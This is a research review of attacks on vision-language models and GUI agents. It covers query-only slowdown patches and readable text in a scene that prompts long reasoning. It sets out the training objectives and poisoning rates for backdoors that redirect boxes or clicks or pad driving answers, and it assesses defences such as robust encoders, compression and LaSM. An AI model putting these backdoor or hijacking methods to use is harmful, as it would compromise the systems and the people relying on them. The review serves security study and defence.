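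Response time rose more than answer length on all three services, so longer answers alone cannot explain the slowdown. If every request has a fixed overhead and every token takes equally long, 38% more tokens can raise response time by at most 38%, but Claude's rose by 129%. The load on the provider's servers may have varied, or the models may have done work that the token counts leave out. Xing and colleagues sent clean and altered images in random order, but this evens out variations in load only over many requests. Their table omits the number of images and the spread of the results. If the 500 queries covered the whole test for a service, that test can have included only a few images.

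The commercial results also lack a comparison with random search. Random patches produced an increase on Qwen3-VL, so some of the increase on the commercial models might have appeared with any patch selected from hundreds.

Ni and colleagues tested their joint attack on the same Gemini model, which provides a partial check. They computed each image and its wordy request on an open model, then sent the pair to Gemini without adapting it. Across 500 cases, the median answer was 1.07 times as long as the clean one, and 18.8% of answers were more than 1.2 times as long. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also reached through an external interface, the median was 1.12 times. ChronoPatch's 42% on Gemini suggests that an attacker gains something by querying the target itself. However, Ni and colleagues' result rests on a clearly stated number of cases and shows almost no effect on the typical request.

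Their attack carried over much better between the five open models they tested. Response time rose by a factor of 1.8 to 13.4 for every combination of source and target model. Part of this probably comes from the wording of the requests.

### Text that asks for a long answer

An attacker can slow down a robot's VLM by placing a sign in front of its camera, without access to the model's weights or a computed perturbation. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, looked for readable text that makes the model reason at length before it chooses an action. The most effective texts combined several demands, such as a calculation, a moral dilemma and a request for an explanation. Measuring the full delay for every candidate text would have been slow, so the researchers used the opening words of each answer to predict whether it would be long.

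They tested the finished texts on 3,000 new road scenes and three VLMs. Every text slowed every model on average, and the strongest raised response time by a factor of 6.96. When they printed the text and filmed it with a camera, response time still rose by a factor of up to 4.74.

These factors are larger than ChronoPatch's on commercial services, but the mechanism is much simpler. The model reads an instruction in the scene and follows it. An operator could tell the model to ignore such text or could filter it out, but neither defense would work against a patch that has no meaning.

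### No counterpart for boxes and clicks

No comparable query-only perturbation attack on boxes or clicks seems to have appeared, although one could easily have been missed because the literature is growing so fast. The two main studies of altered screenshots, by Zhao and colleagues and by Ran and Zhao, both use gradients. The closest attack is Yang and colleagues' search for misleading icons, which needs only the model's clicks but adds visible elements to the screen.

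The gap does not necessarily mean that grounding models are safe from such an attack. A click is a pair of coordinates, so an attacker could use its distance from the correct button as a score, as ChronoPatch uses answer length. Steering the click to a particular button would probably be harder, because the click has to land in a small area, whereas almost any long text is enough for an attack on length. Even attackers with full access to OS-Atlas's weights hit the chosen target in fewer than half of their attempts.

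## Backdoors that redirect boxes or prolong answers (2025–2026)

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a backdoor instead of searching for a weakness in the finished model. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of noise. Researchers have used backdoors to move a VLM's boxes and clicks and to lengthen its answers.

### What the attacker needs

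*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, distinguishes two levels of access. A data-level attacker can only add poisoned examples to data that someone else trains on. Each example pairs an image containing the trigger with the answer the attacker wants. A training-level attacker controls the fine-tuning and can publish the resulting model. This attacker may not need the original training data, since *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method, VLOOD, that plants a backdoor using data from elsewhere.

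In both cases the model learns from a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Training minimises

L = −mean log p(y | x, q) − mean log p(y* | x + r, q),

where the first mean covers the clean examples and the second the poisoned ones. Here x is the image, q the request, y the correct answer, r the trigger and y* the attacker's answer. The model can do well on both terms because the trigger shows which one applies. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so it measures only the first term.

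Tests on clean inputs can still expose a backdoor if it harms the model's normal performance. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (2025) reports that two older methods planted working backdoors in the GUI agent OS-Atlas but noticeably worsened its performance on ordinary tasks.

The compute-heavy optimisation happens before the victim receives the model. Afterwards the attacker only has to add a fixed trigger to an image, or run a small network once to generate the trigger. They don't need gradients from the victim's system. They also don't need to know what the user will ask, because the poisoned examples paired the trigger with many different requests. The attacker must still get an image containing the trigger into the model's input.

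### A faint cue for any object

A fixed wrong answer is of limited use in grounding, because the attacker may want the model to point to a "buy" button on one page and an advertisement on the next. *IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor that lets the attacker name the target in words. In one example, the user asks for "boy left", but the attacker has named "girl right", so the model returns the girl's box.

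A generator network takes the picture and the attacker's description and produces a faint pattern the same size as the picture. The attacker then adds the pattern to the picture. The generator is a U-Net, a type of network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking stages to the enlarging ones. Attention layers feed in the description before and during the enlargement.

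Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images. For each one, they chose an annotated object as the target, took the user's request from a different object in the same picture, and set the target's box as the answer. They then trained the generator and the VLM together on

L = L_clean + L_poisoned + 0.5 · L_rec.

L_clean rewards correct boxes on ordinary pictures, L_poisoned rewards the attacker's box on altered ones, and L_rec penalises visible differences between the two versions of a picture. Joint training lets the generator find patterns that the VLM can learn to follow. On RefCOCO with InternVL-2.5-8B, the attack success rate was 66.9% with joint training and 50.1% when the researchers trained the generator for invisibility first and the VLM afterwards. Doubling the weight of L_rec made the pattern fainter but cut the success rate to 48.7%.

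The next table gives the share of altered pictures for which the model returned the attacker's target, then accuracy on clean pictures without and with the backdoor. Success means an IoU above 0.5 with the target's box. On ShowUI, a set of web screenshots, it means the centre of the predicted box falls inside the target.

| Validation set | LLaVA-1.5-7B: success | Clean accuracy | InternVL-2.5-8B: success | Clean accuracy | Ferret-7B: success | Clean accuracy |
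|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 58.9% | 82.1 → 80.7% | 66.9% | 90.3 → 89.5% | 48.9% | 87.5 → 85.3% |
| RefCOCO+ | 54.7% | 69.6 → 71.4% | 68.1% | 85.2 → 84.1% | 40.7% | 80.8 → 78.5% |
| RefCOCOg | 47.3% | 78.0 → 77.6% | 50.2% | 86.7 → 84.6% | 35.3% | 83.9 → 81.7% |
| Flickr30k Entities | 40.0% | 75.4 → 73.2% | 45.8% | 81.9 → 80.3% | 53.8% | 80.4 → 77.5% |
| ShowUI | 25.7% | 63.7 → 61.0% | 32.3% | 76.7 → 75.7% | 34.7% | 79.0 → 77.7% |

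Poisoning only 1% of the images lowered success by about five points. Li and colleagues report a loss of clean accuracy of under 3%, which is true of these validation sets, but Ferret lost about four points on two of the test sets. The backdoored InternVL also scored 78.4 on MMBench, a general test of VLMs, compared with 82.7 for the clean model. A careful user might notice that gap but could easily attribute it to fine-tuning on a narrow task.

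Giving the generator the picture as well as the description sometimes makes little difference. Li and colleagues adapted Imperio, an earlier backdoor for image classifiers whose pattern depends only on the description. On InternVL, it reached 65.5% on RefCOCO, almost as high as IAG, and did slightly better than IAG on RefCOCOg. IAG had a clearer advantage on web pages, where it reached 32.3% and Imperio 16.0%.

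In another test, InternVL received the generator's pattern without the photograph and still returned the attacker's box in 63.0% of RefCOCO cases. Li and colleagues conclude that the pattern contains semantic cues. It probably also indicates the target's position, perhaps through faint outlines of the photograph, since a description alone would rarely be enough for the model to draw the right box.

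The altered pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31 to 32 decibels, or a typical change of 6 or 7 in each colour value on the 0 to 255 scale. Li and colleagues cite 30 decibels as the rough point above which people stop noticing a change. The penalty keeps the average change small but, unlike a perturbation budget, does not cap the change to any one pixel.

They also argue that the attack needs a backdoor, because PGD on an unmodified model hit the target in only 4 to 5% of RefCOCO cases. But they ran PGD for 50 steps with a perturbation budget of 8, and each step was one fiftieth of that budget, so a pixel could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction at every step. The 2024 attack that gave objects their neighbours' boxes used twice the budget and much larger steps, and it reached about 30% on a different model. The backdoor probably has an advantage, but a smaller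 one than their comparison suggests.

A model backdoored on one of the three RefCOCO sets returned the attacker's box in 54 to 65% of cases on the other two. This is an easy test of transfer, since all three sets use photographs from MS-COCO. Li and colleagues trained a separate backdoor into each model in their experiments, although they claim transfer across models in the abstract. The method also worked for question answering, where LLaVA produced a hateful sentence chosen by the attacker in 95% of cases. The test used the same 1,000 sentences as training, so the model did not have to produce any new ones.

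### Defences tried on IAG

Li and colleagues tested eight defences on InternVL:

| Defence | RefCOCO+: success | Clean accuracy | RefCOCOg: success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 84.1% | 50.2% | 84.6% |
| Spectral Signature (detection) | 67.5% | 83.2% | 50.8% | 84.8% |
| Beatrix (detection) | 67.2% | 82.9% | 54.2% | 83.2% |
| Mean filter | 68.2% | 83.5% | 49.1% | 82.1% |
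| Median filter | 68.5% | 84.5% | 48.5% | 82.7% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 61.6% | 72.8% | 41.4% | 82.0% |
| Retraining on clean data | 63.9% | 84.2% | 47.2% | 84.1% |
| 8-bit weights | 67.5% | 83.6% | 50.1% | 83.6% |
| PAR (retraining with perturbed embeddings) | 67.8% | 83.2% | 50.9% | 82.6% |

JPEG compression weakened the attack most, but more than four fifths of its success remained. Compression had removed most of the effect of click attacks on finished models, at least when the attacker had not prepared for it. Li and colleagues stress that JPEG also greatly reduces clean accuracy, by up to 14.5 points on RefCOCO. On RefCOCOg, clean accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, while the attack's success fell by 8.8. It is unclear why the loss of clean accuracy differs so much between datasets with such similar photographs.

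The tests of the two detection methods provide little evidence about whether a user could discover the backdoor. The paper reports how well the attack worked after each method was applied, but not how many poisoned examples each method found. Spectral Signature also searches for suspicious examples in the training data, which someone who downloads only the finished weights does not have.

### A noise patch that survives retraining

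*VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler trigger than IAG, a 20 × 20 pixel patch of noise that makes a GUI agent click on the patch whatever the instruction. An attacker could hide the patch in a product picture or a profile photo. IAG's pattern covers the whole image, so it is harder to insert for someone who controls only part of a screen. The VisualTrap attacker also needs less access, because adding poisoned examples to the grounding training data is enough.

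With 10% of that data poisoned, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B clicked on the patch in 94.1% and 94.8% of tests on ScreenSpot, an earlier version of the benchmark used in the click attacks. Their clean accuracy stayed within a point of normal. These rates are much higher than IAG's, probably because the model only has to find a distinctive patch, not work out which of many objects the attacker means.

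Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean data for complete agent tasks, as a company might after downloading a public model. The smaller model still acted on the patch in 73 to 75% of phone tests and 91 to 94% of web tests. The larger model did so in 86 to 91% of phone tests and 97 to 98% of web tests.

The backdoor survived better in the vision encoder than in the language model. On phone tests with the smaller VLM, the backdoor's success rate dropped to between 9% and 17% when the poisoned training had changed only the language model, but stayed at about 75% when it had changed only the vision encoder. Ye and colleagues tried extra training on clean grounding data as a defence. This cut the success rate of a backdoor in the language model from 80% to 40%, but had little effect on one in the vision encoder, even with half as much data as the original grounding training.

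The patch was less reliable on unfamiliar screens. When GPT-4o planned the actions and the poisoned model only located the elements, it succeeded 82 to 88% of the time on web pages but only 39 to 42% on desktop screenshots. Ye and colleagues suspect the cause is the desktop images' higher resolution, since resizing a large image also alters the patch.

### Reflections that delay the answer

A backdoor can also prolong answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, chose a trigger that would not look out of place on the road, a faint reflection of an object such as a bicycle or a bus. They made it by blending a second picture x_R into the camera image x:

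x′ = x + α · (x_R ⊗ k), with α between 0.1 and 0.3.

The kernel k makes the added picture look like a reflection, and α sets its strength. The researchers altered 10% of the training images in DriveLM, a set of questions about driving scenes. They placed a long, irrelevant passage before each correct answer, either a funny story or a notice that the model was out of date. They then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-Adapter on the altered data.

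The attack counted as successful when the model wrote the added passage. Depending on the reflected object, this happened in these shares of the altered test images:

| Model | Funny story | Update notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0–22% | 12–46% |
| LLaMA-Adapter 7B | 13–28% | 22–43% |

At this poisoning rate, most reflections did not set off the backdoor. On LLaMA-Adapter, bicycle reflections set it off in 3% of cases when 5% of the images were poisoned and in 71% when 20% were. The paper lists identical results for the two passages at every rate except 10%, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

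Liu and colleagues also found that, for every type of reflection, LLaMA-Adapter gave longer answers on average to altered images than to clean ones. In the example for which they give figures, which pairs motorbike reflections with the funny story, the average rose 29%, from 176.7 to 228.8 words. The story appeared in 28% of these answers, so each affected answer was probably about 186 words longer. That is roughly 250 tokens, which would take 1 to 3 seconds to generate at the speeds measured for small VLMs on a laptop.

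Liu and colleagues describe the effect as a dangerous delay, but they report neither response times in seconds nor driving outcomes such as late braking or collisions. Whether the delay matters also depends on how the rest of the vehicle uses the answer. The passage comes first, so the vehicle would have to wait for all of it before receiving any useful information. In many attacks on finished models, the useful part of the answer can come before the padding.

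The claim that the answers remain good is well supported only for LLaMA-Adapter, whose combined quality score stayed at about 57 out of 100. Qwen2-VL's score ranged from 27 to 54, depending on the reflection and the passage. The paper does not make clear whether these scores come from clean or altered images. Some of the backdoored models might fail an ordinary test if the images were clean, but if they were altered, the trigger may have reduced answer quality as well as speed.

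The backdoor also responded to reflections it had not been trained on. A model trained with reflections in the front camera wrote the passage for 43% of front-camera triggers and 37% of rear-camera triggers. Similar objects, such as bicycles and motorbikes, could also be used interchangeably as triggers. An attacker therefore has some freedom in placing the trigger, but real reflections might set off the backdoor by accident and reveal it. All the reflections in the tests were digital.

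### Supply chains and detection

Unlike an attack on a finished model, a backdoor works only if the victim trains on the attacker's data or uses weights derived from the attacker's model. IAG requires the second, stronger condition because its generator and the VLM have to train together. VisualTrap and the reflection attack need only poisoned data, but 5 to 10% of a training set is a large share for an outsider to contribute unnoticed. An insider, or someone who publishes a dataset that others adopt, could more plausibly do it. A backdoor affects every system built on the compromised weights, whereas adversarial images computed against one model often work poorly on another.

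Once triggered, the reflection backdoor should be the easiest to recognise, since an operator could search the logs for the odd opening it repeats. A box around the wrong object looks like an ordinary mistake. Repeated clicks on the same advertisement might attract attention, but Ye and colleagues warn that monitoring becomes difficult in tasks with many steps.

There is little evidence on whether these backdoors can be detected before they activate. *BackdoorVLM* covers 12 attack methods and five behaviours, such as refusing to answer or naming the wrong object, but none of these behaviours moves a box or greatly prolongs an answer. The closest one adds a fixed sentence to the end of a normal answer. The benchmark also doesn't test methods for detecting poisoned data or removing a backdoor, which the paper lists as a limitation.

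Its results do show that scores on clean inputs are a poor guide to whether a model has a working backdoor. The backdoored versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL scored only about 1.5 points lower than the original models on questions about images, a difference that ordinary fine-tuning could explain. Captioning scores rose sharply, from 37.6 to about 138 on Qwen2.5-VL, probably because fine-tuning had changed the style of the captions. In LLaVA, a small patch of noise almost never activated the refusal backdoor when 1% of the data was poisoned, but activated it 99% of the time when 5% was poisoned. Those two models' scores on ordinary questions differed by only about one point.

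## Robust vision encoders and input transformations as defences of grounding (2025–2026)

Most tests of defences for VLMs score captions and answers to questions. These scores are only indirect evidence about grounding, because a defended model might describe a picture correctly and still draw the box around the wrong object. Only three sets of tests provide direct evidence. One covers boxes from an older type of model, one covers clicks after JPEG compression or blurring, and one covers screens with pop-up windows.

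### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training adjusts a model's weights until it gives correct answers on images that an attacker has altered. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it for VLMs as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ]

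Here θ stands for the weights, x for the image, p for the request and y for the correct answer. L is the negative log-probability of that answer, and E is the average over the training data. Each training step uses PGD to find a perturbation that makes the correct answer unlikely, then changes the weights to make it likely again. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the trained model has no guarantee of robustness. With three PGD steps per image, training takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training.

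The answer y could be a box instead of a caption, but in practice most adversarial training for VLMs uses class labels, captions or general instructions, and many researchers harden only the vision encoder. FARE, a common method of this kind, trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of an altered image close to the original encoder's embeddings of the clean one. The embedding attack on grounding tries to maximise the same distance.

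A hardened encoder might protect predicted locations because the language model receives the image only through the embeddings. Suppose no perturbation within the budget can move the embeddings by more than r, and the score of any coordinate digit changes by at most K times the distance they move. The correct digit's score can then fall by at most Kr and any other digit's score can rise by at most Kr, so the correct digit keeps the highest score if its original margin was more than 2Kr. The same reasoning applies to the words of a caption.

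However, adversarial training does not establish such a bound, and a robust encoder can protect descriptions more than bounding boxes. A picture of a dog has the same class label wherever the dog stands, so training on labels does little to keep the encoder's information about position stable.

### Captions and questions with a robust encoder

Malik and colleagues published their study in June 2026. They replaced the CLIP vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B with several adversarially trained ones. Training a whole VLM for every candidate is expensive, so they first ran a cheaper alignment test. For each robust encoder φ_r, they learned a matrix W that maps its output into the space of CLIP's encoder φ_c:

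min_W mean( 1 − cos( φ_c(x), W φ_r(x) ) )

(The paper's appendix gives a squared distance instead of the cosine.) They then used PGD to alter pictures within a budget of 1, and classified them by comparing their mapped embeddings with CLIP's embeddings of the class names. Encoders adversarially trained on huge collections of captioned web images did much better than encoders trained only on ImageNet.

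Malik and colleagues say this test predicts which encoders will work well in a VLM. The prediction held, but only three of the encoders in the published test results went into a VLM, and one of them, ViT-B/16, is far smaller than the other two. The encoders that did best in the VLM, two versions of AdvXLCLIP, do not appear in those results. The test also measures only whether the model recognises what a picture shows.

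The main evaluation used 500 images from each of two captioning and four question-answering datasets. The weaker attack ran 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically, against one reference caption or answer. The stronger attack used several references, then was repeated at higher numerical precision on the images where it had failed. Each cell gives the CIDEr score for captions, which measures agreement with human-written captions, followed by the accuracy on questions in percent.

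| Vision encoder | Clean | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 8, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (not robust) | 100.3 / 54.6 | 9.6 / 14.0 | 5.1 / 12.5 | 1.1 / 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 / 48.5 | 55.0 / 30.9 | 39.0 / 25.9 | 13.0 / 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 / 36.6 | 36.6 / 26.1 | 20.3 / 19.1 | 7.3 / 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 / 45.8 | 73.6 / 35.2 | 56.3 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 / 51.9 | 81.5 / 43.0 | 64.1 / 32.5 | 41.6 / 25.9 |
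| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the VLM | 92.1 / 49.4 | 81.2 / 43.0 | 65.3 / 34.0 | 43.5 / 30.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing a better encoder. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder it replaces and lowers scores on clean images by only a few points. Adversarially training the rest of the VLM added 4.3 points on question answering under the stronger attack. It added only 1.9 points on captioning, which could be chance with so few images, and lowered the clean captioning score by 4.0 points.

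With the ordinary CLIP encoder, which was not robust to begin with, the same training lowered the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and question accuracy on clean images from 54.5% to 36.5%, while scores under the stronger attack stayed at or near zero. Updating the robust encoder during this stage lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Keeping the robust encoder fixed and training only the connector and the language model on altered images worked best.

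Malik and colleagues also ran a targeted attack to make the model write a chosen caption. It succeeded almost every time on the ordinary model and most of the time on FARE at a budget of 8, but rarely on the models with AdvXLCLIP-L. This test covered only 25 images with three target captions each.

The study did not test grounding. Its other experiments cover jailbreaks, ordinary image corruptions and POPE, a benchmark for recognising whether an object is present in a picture, and none of them requires the model to output a box or a click. A grounding test would have been feasible, since Li and colleagues measured boxes from LLaVA-1.5-7B in their backdoor experiments.

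The TextVQA results give some reason for concern about screenshots, because TextVQA requires the model to read text in the picture, as a GUI model must read button labels. On clean images, FARE scored 28% lower than the ordinary model on TextVQA, but only 11% lower on VQAv2, a set of general questions. AdvXLCLIP-L scored 9% and 4% lower. Robust encoders seem to lose more fine detail than general content, although the best ones lose much less of both. FARE also ran at 336 × 336 pixels in these tests, a resolution far too low for most screenshots.

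### Boxes from a smaller model

In December 2025, *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* reported direct measurements on bounding boxes. Its method, function-word de-attention, targets words such as "the", "of" and "is". These words carry little meaning, so the researchers suspected that a perturbation could easily attach them to the wrong part of an image. In an initial image-caption matching test, removing function words made the attack less successful, while removing verbs or adjectives did not.

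The grounding tests used ALBEF, which has an image encoder, a text encoder and a fusion encoder that combines the two. It is much smaller than current VLMs and does not write its answer as text, so it has no coordinate tokens to attack. In the fusion encoder, each word gathers information from the image through cross-attention:

Att = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

Q comes from the words, K and V come from the image patches, and d is the length of the vectors. The method repeats this calculation with all words except the function words masked out. It does so once with the softmax over patches and once with the softmax over words, then subtracts each result from the original and keeps the smaller value:

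Att′ = min( Att − G(A_patches), Att − G(A_words) )

G controls the strength of the subtraction. The researchers applied the subtraction to half of the attention heads in the first two layers of the fusion encoder, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary images. Because the training includes no altered images, it takes far less compute than adversarial training. Deleting the function words would have taken even less, but in the matching task it lowered clean performance and hardly improved robustness.

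The next table gives average success rates on RefCOCO+ over two test sets and three attacks: PGD, APGD, and a version of APGD that masks the function words to get around the defence. The targeted attack is meant to move the prediction to another object in the picture. TeCoA, like FARE, is a form of adversarial training, and both used a training perturbation budget of only 1 here.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Targeted, budget 2 | Targeted, budget 4 | Untargeted, budget 2 | Untargeted, budget 4 |
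|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 26.4% |
| TeCoA | 55.6% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 11.7% | 14.1% |
| FARE | 55.1% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| De-attention | 57.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% | – | – |
| TeCoA and de-attention | 55.7% | – | – | 11.7% | 13.6% |
| FARE and de-attention | 54.8% | – | – | 12.4% | 13.7% |

The main result is a relative reduction of about 90% in the success rate of targeted attacks. Fewer than one in ten of these attacks succeeded against the undefended model, so the absolute reduction is seven or eight percentage points.

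The attack may also have been weak. PGD's success on one of the two test sets fell from 6.07% to 4.39% when the budget rose from 2 to 4. Every perturbation allowed at 2 is also allowed at 4, so a well-optimised attack should never do worse at the larger budget. Against MiniGPT-v2, a similar attack with a budget of 16 reached about 30%.

Adversarial training provided most of the protection against untargeted attacks, roughly halving their success rate. This is direct evidence that it can protect a model's ability to locate objects, though only on a small model and at small budgets. Adding de-attention changed the average success rate by about one point at most. With a budget of 2, PGD succeeded slightly more often when de-attention was added to either method, although the paper describes the addition as a consistent improvement against all attacks.

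According to the paper, the method has not been applied to models such as LLaVA and Qwen. These models have no separate fusion encoder, so the subtraction would need a new design, and the results on ALBEF don't show how well the new design would work.

### Clicks after compression and blurring

An operator can also process each screenshot before the model receives it, without changing the model. Ran and Zhao tested JPEG compression at quality 75 and a light Gaussian blur (standard deviation 1, over 3 × 3 pixels) against their MissClick attacks. Clean accuracy in the table covers all of ScreenSpot-v2, but the attack success rates again cover only tasks the model solved without an attack.

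| Model | Processing | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | None | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| | JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| | Blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround | None | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| | JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| | Blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

Simple JPEG compression has a large effect against the untargeted attack. The share of all tasks that OS-Atlas solves both before and during the attack rises from about 21% without processing to about 68% with compression. For UGround, the share rises from 24% to 73%, and compression lowers its clean accuracy by less than one point. JPEG compression was far less effective against the IAG backdoor.

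The defence itself probably causes some of the remaining untargeted "successes". Compression lowered OS-Atlas's clean accuracy by 4.95 points, so it must have turned at least 5.9% of previously correct clicks into misses, which count as successes for the attack. The targeted rates are less affected, because an accidental miss rarely lands on the attacker's button.

Ran and Zhao did not test cropping or resizing, which can interfere with a click more directly. If the operator crops the left tenth of a screenshot whose coordinates run from 0 to 1,000, a button at horizontal position 200 moves to (200 − 100)/0.9 = 111 in the cropped picture. Unless the software converts the model's answer back, the click misses by 89 units, or 9% of the screen's width. A button at position 50 is cropped out. Cropping can also change which element an instruction describes, for example "the leftmost icon". A caption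 usually stays correct after such changes, since "a dog on a sofa" remains true without the edge of the picture.

Resizing the whole screenshot leaves relative coordinates unchanged but removes detail. At half size, a 38 × 22 pixel icon shrinks to 19 × 11 pixels, shorter than one 14 × 14 patch. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, low resolution alone cut OS-Atlas's accuracy by almost half. A transformation that looks harmless in a captioning test may therefore be a poor choice for a GUI agent.

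### Pop-up windows

Blurring does little against a visible pop-up that prompts the agent to click "confirm". *LaSM* (CVPR 2026) describes a layer-wise scaling mechanism that defends against such pop-ups without retraining. It multiplies values inside selected layers by a coefficient α, usually slightly above 1, to shift the model's attention back to the parts of the screen that matter for the task.

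In one test, the researchers put pop-ups of 12 designs into 200 screenshots and asked the models which button to press. With the best α for each model, the defence succeeded in 94.79% of cases on Qwen2-VL-7B, up from 1.42%, and in 89.57% on LLaVA-1.6-13B, up from 50.24%. The defence is sensitive to α. Qwen2-VL did best at α = 1.10, but succeeded in only 29% of cases at 1.05 and 16% at 1.30. The models answered with the name of a button, not with coordinates. Every screen contained a pop-up, so a model that always chose to close something would have done very well.

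A second test is better evidence about clicks. It used OS-Atlas-7B-Pro on 224 phone tasks that the model had completed without a mistake. The researchers inserted a pop-up at one step of each task, and the model had to close it and then carry on:

| Position of the pop-up | Pop-up closed, without → with LaSM | Whole task completed, without → with LaSM |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 19.6% → 41.9% | 18.8% → 30.4% |
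| Middle | 33.9% → 42.9% | 32.1% → 35.3% |
| Bottom | 38.8% → 59.4% | 35.7% → 46.9% |

LaSM helped in every pop-up position, but most tasks still failed. For pop-ups at the top, a written warning to ignore them raised completion to 24.6% by itself. Combining the warning with LaSM gave 26.3%, which was lower than LaSM alone.

The paper calls the loss in normal performance negligible because the share of correct steps fell only from 80.02% to 78.70%. Those figures combine 687 ordinary screens with 224 that contain a pop-up. Without a defence, the model got 729 of the 911 steps right, which matches all 687 ordinary steps plus 42 with a pop-up. With LaSM, it got 717 right, including about 94 with a pop-up, which leaves only about 623 ordinary steps. The scaling therefore seems to have spoiled about 9% of the ordinary steps that the model had previously got right. This would explain why the model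 closed many more pop-ups but completed relatively few additional tasks, a gap the paper points out.

The paper reports that the defence often failed in two situations. On a nearly empty screen, the model tended to follow the pop-up because there was little else to attend to. While entering text, it usually ignored the pop-up and kept typing.

### Attackers who know the defence

Ran and Zhao computed their images without taking compression or blurring into account, and they warn that the results do not establish robustness against an attacker who does. An adaptive attack includes the defence in the optimisation. If T is the transformation that the operator applies, the attacker looks for

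min_δ E_T [ L( T(x + δ) ) ],

where L is the attacker's objective and the average runs over all the random choices the defence might make. A fixed blur involves no random choice. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so gradients pass through it without difficulty. JPEG rounds numbers, which blocks the gradient, but the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing it. The resulting perturbation would have to survive the processing, which may require a larger budget or more optimisation steps. It could still be far more effective than the 13 to 21% in the table suggests.

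Malik and colleagues tried a partly adaptive attack on random noise. They added noise to each image before an ordinary LLaVA received it, which raised caption and question scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The noise brought the embeddings of altered images closer to those of the clean ones, raising the average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. Most of the benefit remained when the attacker averaged the objective over several noisy copies. The researchers nevertheless say that it does not extend to a fully adaptive attacker with complete access, and they recommend noise only as a practical defence when the attacker does not know how the operator processes images. (They call this setting "black-box", although the attacker has the model's weights.)

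Random noise would be worth testing as a defence for click prediction, because OS-Atlas and UGround lose little accuracy when noise is added to clean screenshots. Noise also avoids the problems of cropping because it does not move anything on the screen.

In tests of function-word de-attention on matching captions to images, the results depended heavily on the choice of attack. With ALBEF and a budget of 2, ordinary APGD succeeded in 14.7% of cases without the defence and 12.4% with it. When the attack masked the function words, the rates were 65.9% and 58.7%, so testing only with ordinary APGD would have made both versions seem fairly safe. On a related model, TCL, the masked attack succeeded slightly more often against the defended version than against the original.

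A certified defence avoids this dependence on the attack by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the result. For a GUI agent, the proof would have to show that the click always stays inside the correct button. None of the defences above offers such a proof, and none of the experiments tests the predicted boxes or clicks of an adversarially trained large generative VLM under attack. Other researchers may have done either, so the absence of both from these studies does not show that such defences cannot work.

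## When a longer answer becomes an outage, and what limits achieve (2026)

Slowdown attacks are in one respect easier to defend against than attacks on grounding, where the defence has to keep a box or a click in the right place. An operator can stop every answer after a fixed number of tokens. How much this limit helps depends on when a long answer does harm. A response that takes three times as long may annoy one user, hold up thousands of others, or make a robot act too late. Gu and colleagues argue in their September 2026 survey that the amplification factor alone can't separate these cases, and they give a short formula for what else matters.

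### From one slow stage to a missed deadline

Suppose a request normally takes time T, and the stage under attack accounts for a share f of it. If the attack makes that stage A times as long, the stage takes A·f·T and the rest still takes (1 − f)·T. The whole request then takes

1 + f(A − 1)

times as long as before. If the system needs the answer within a deadline D, the attack causes a miss only if

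A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

If decoding normally takes 60% of a request's total time and the deadline is twice that total, an attack must multiply decoding time by a factor A greater than 1 + 1/0.6 = 2.67 to make the request miss its deadline. An attack that doubles decoding time makes the request take 1.6 times as long, so it still meets the deadline. The threshold for A falls to 2.11 if decoding takes 90% of the time and rises to 6 if it takes 20%.

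The formula explains why, in one setting of the 2022 captioning attack, 271% more decoder passes increased the response time by only 8%. The decoder must normally have taken about 3% of the response time (0.08/2.71).

The share of time spent on decoding also varies between requests to the same model. In the laptop timings for InternVL3-1B, a request with 300 input tokens and a 400-token description spends 83% of its time on decoding, while one with a three-token answer spends 3.5%. To double the response time, an attacker has to make the description 2.2 times as long, which adds about 480 tokens, or the short answer 30 times as long, which adds only about 86. The short answer can therefore take less work to attack, despite the larger factor.

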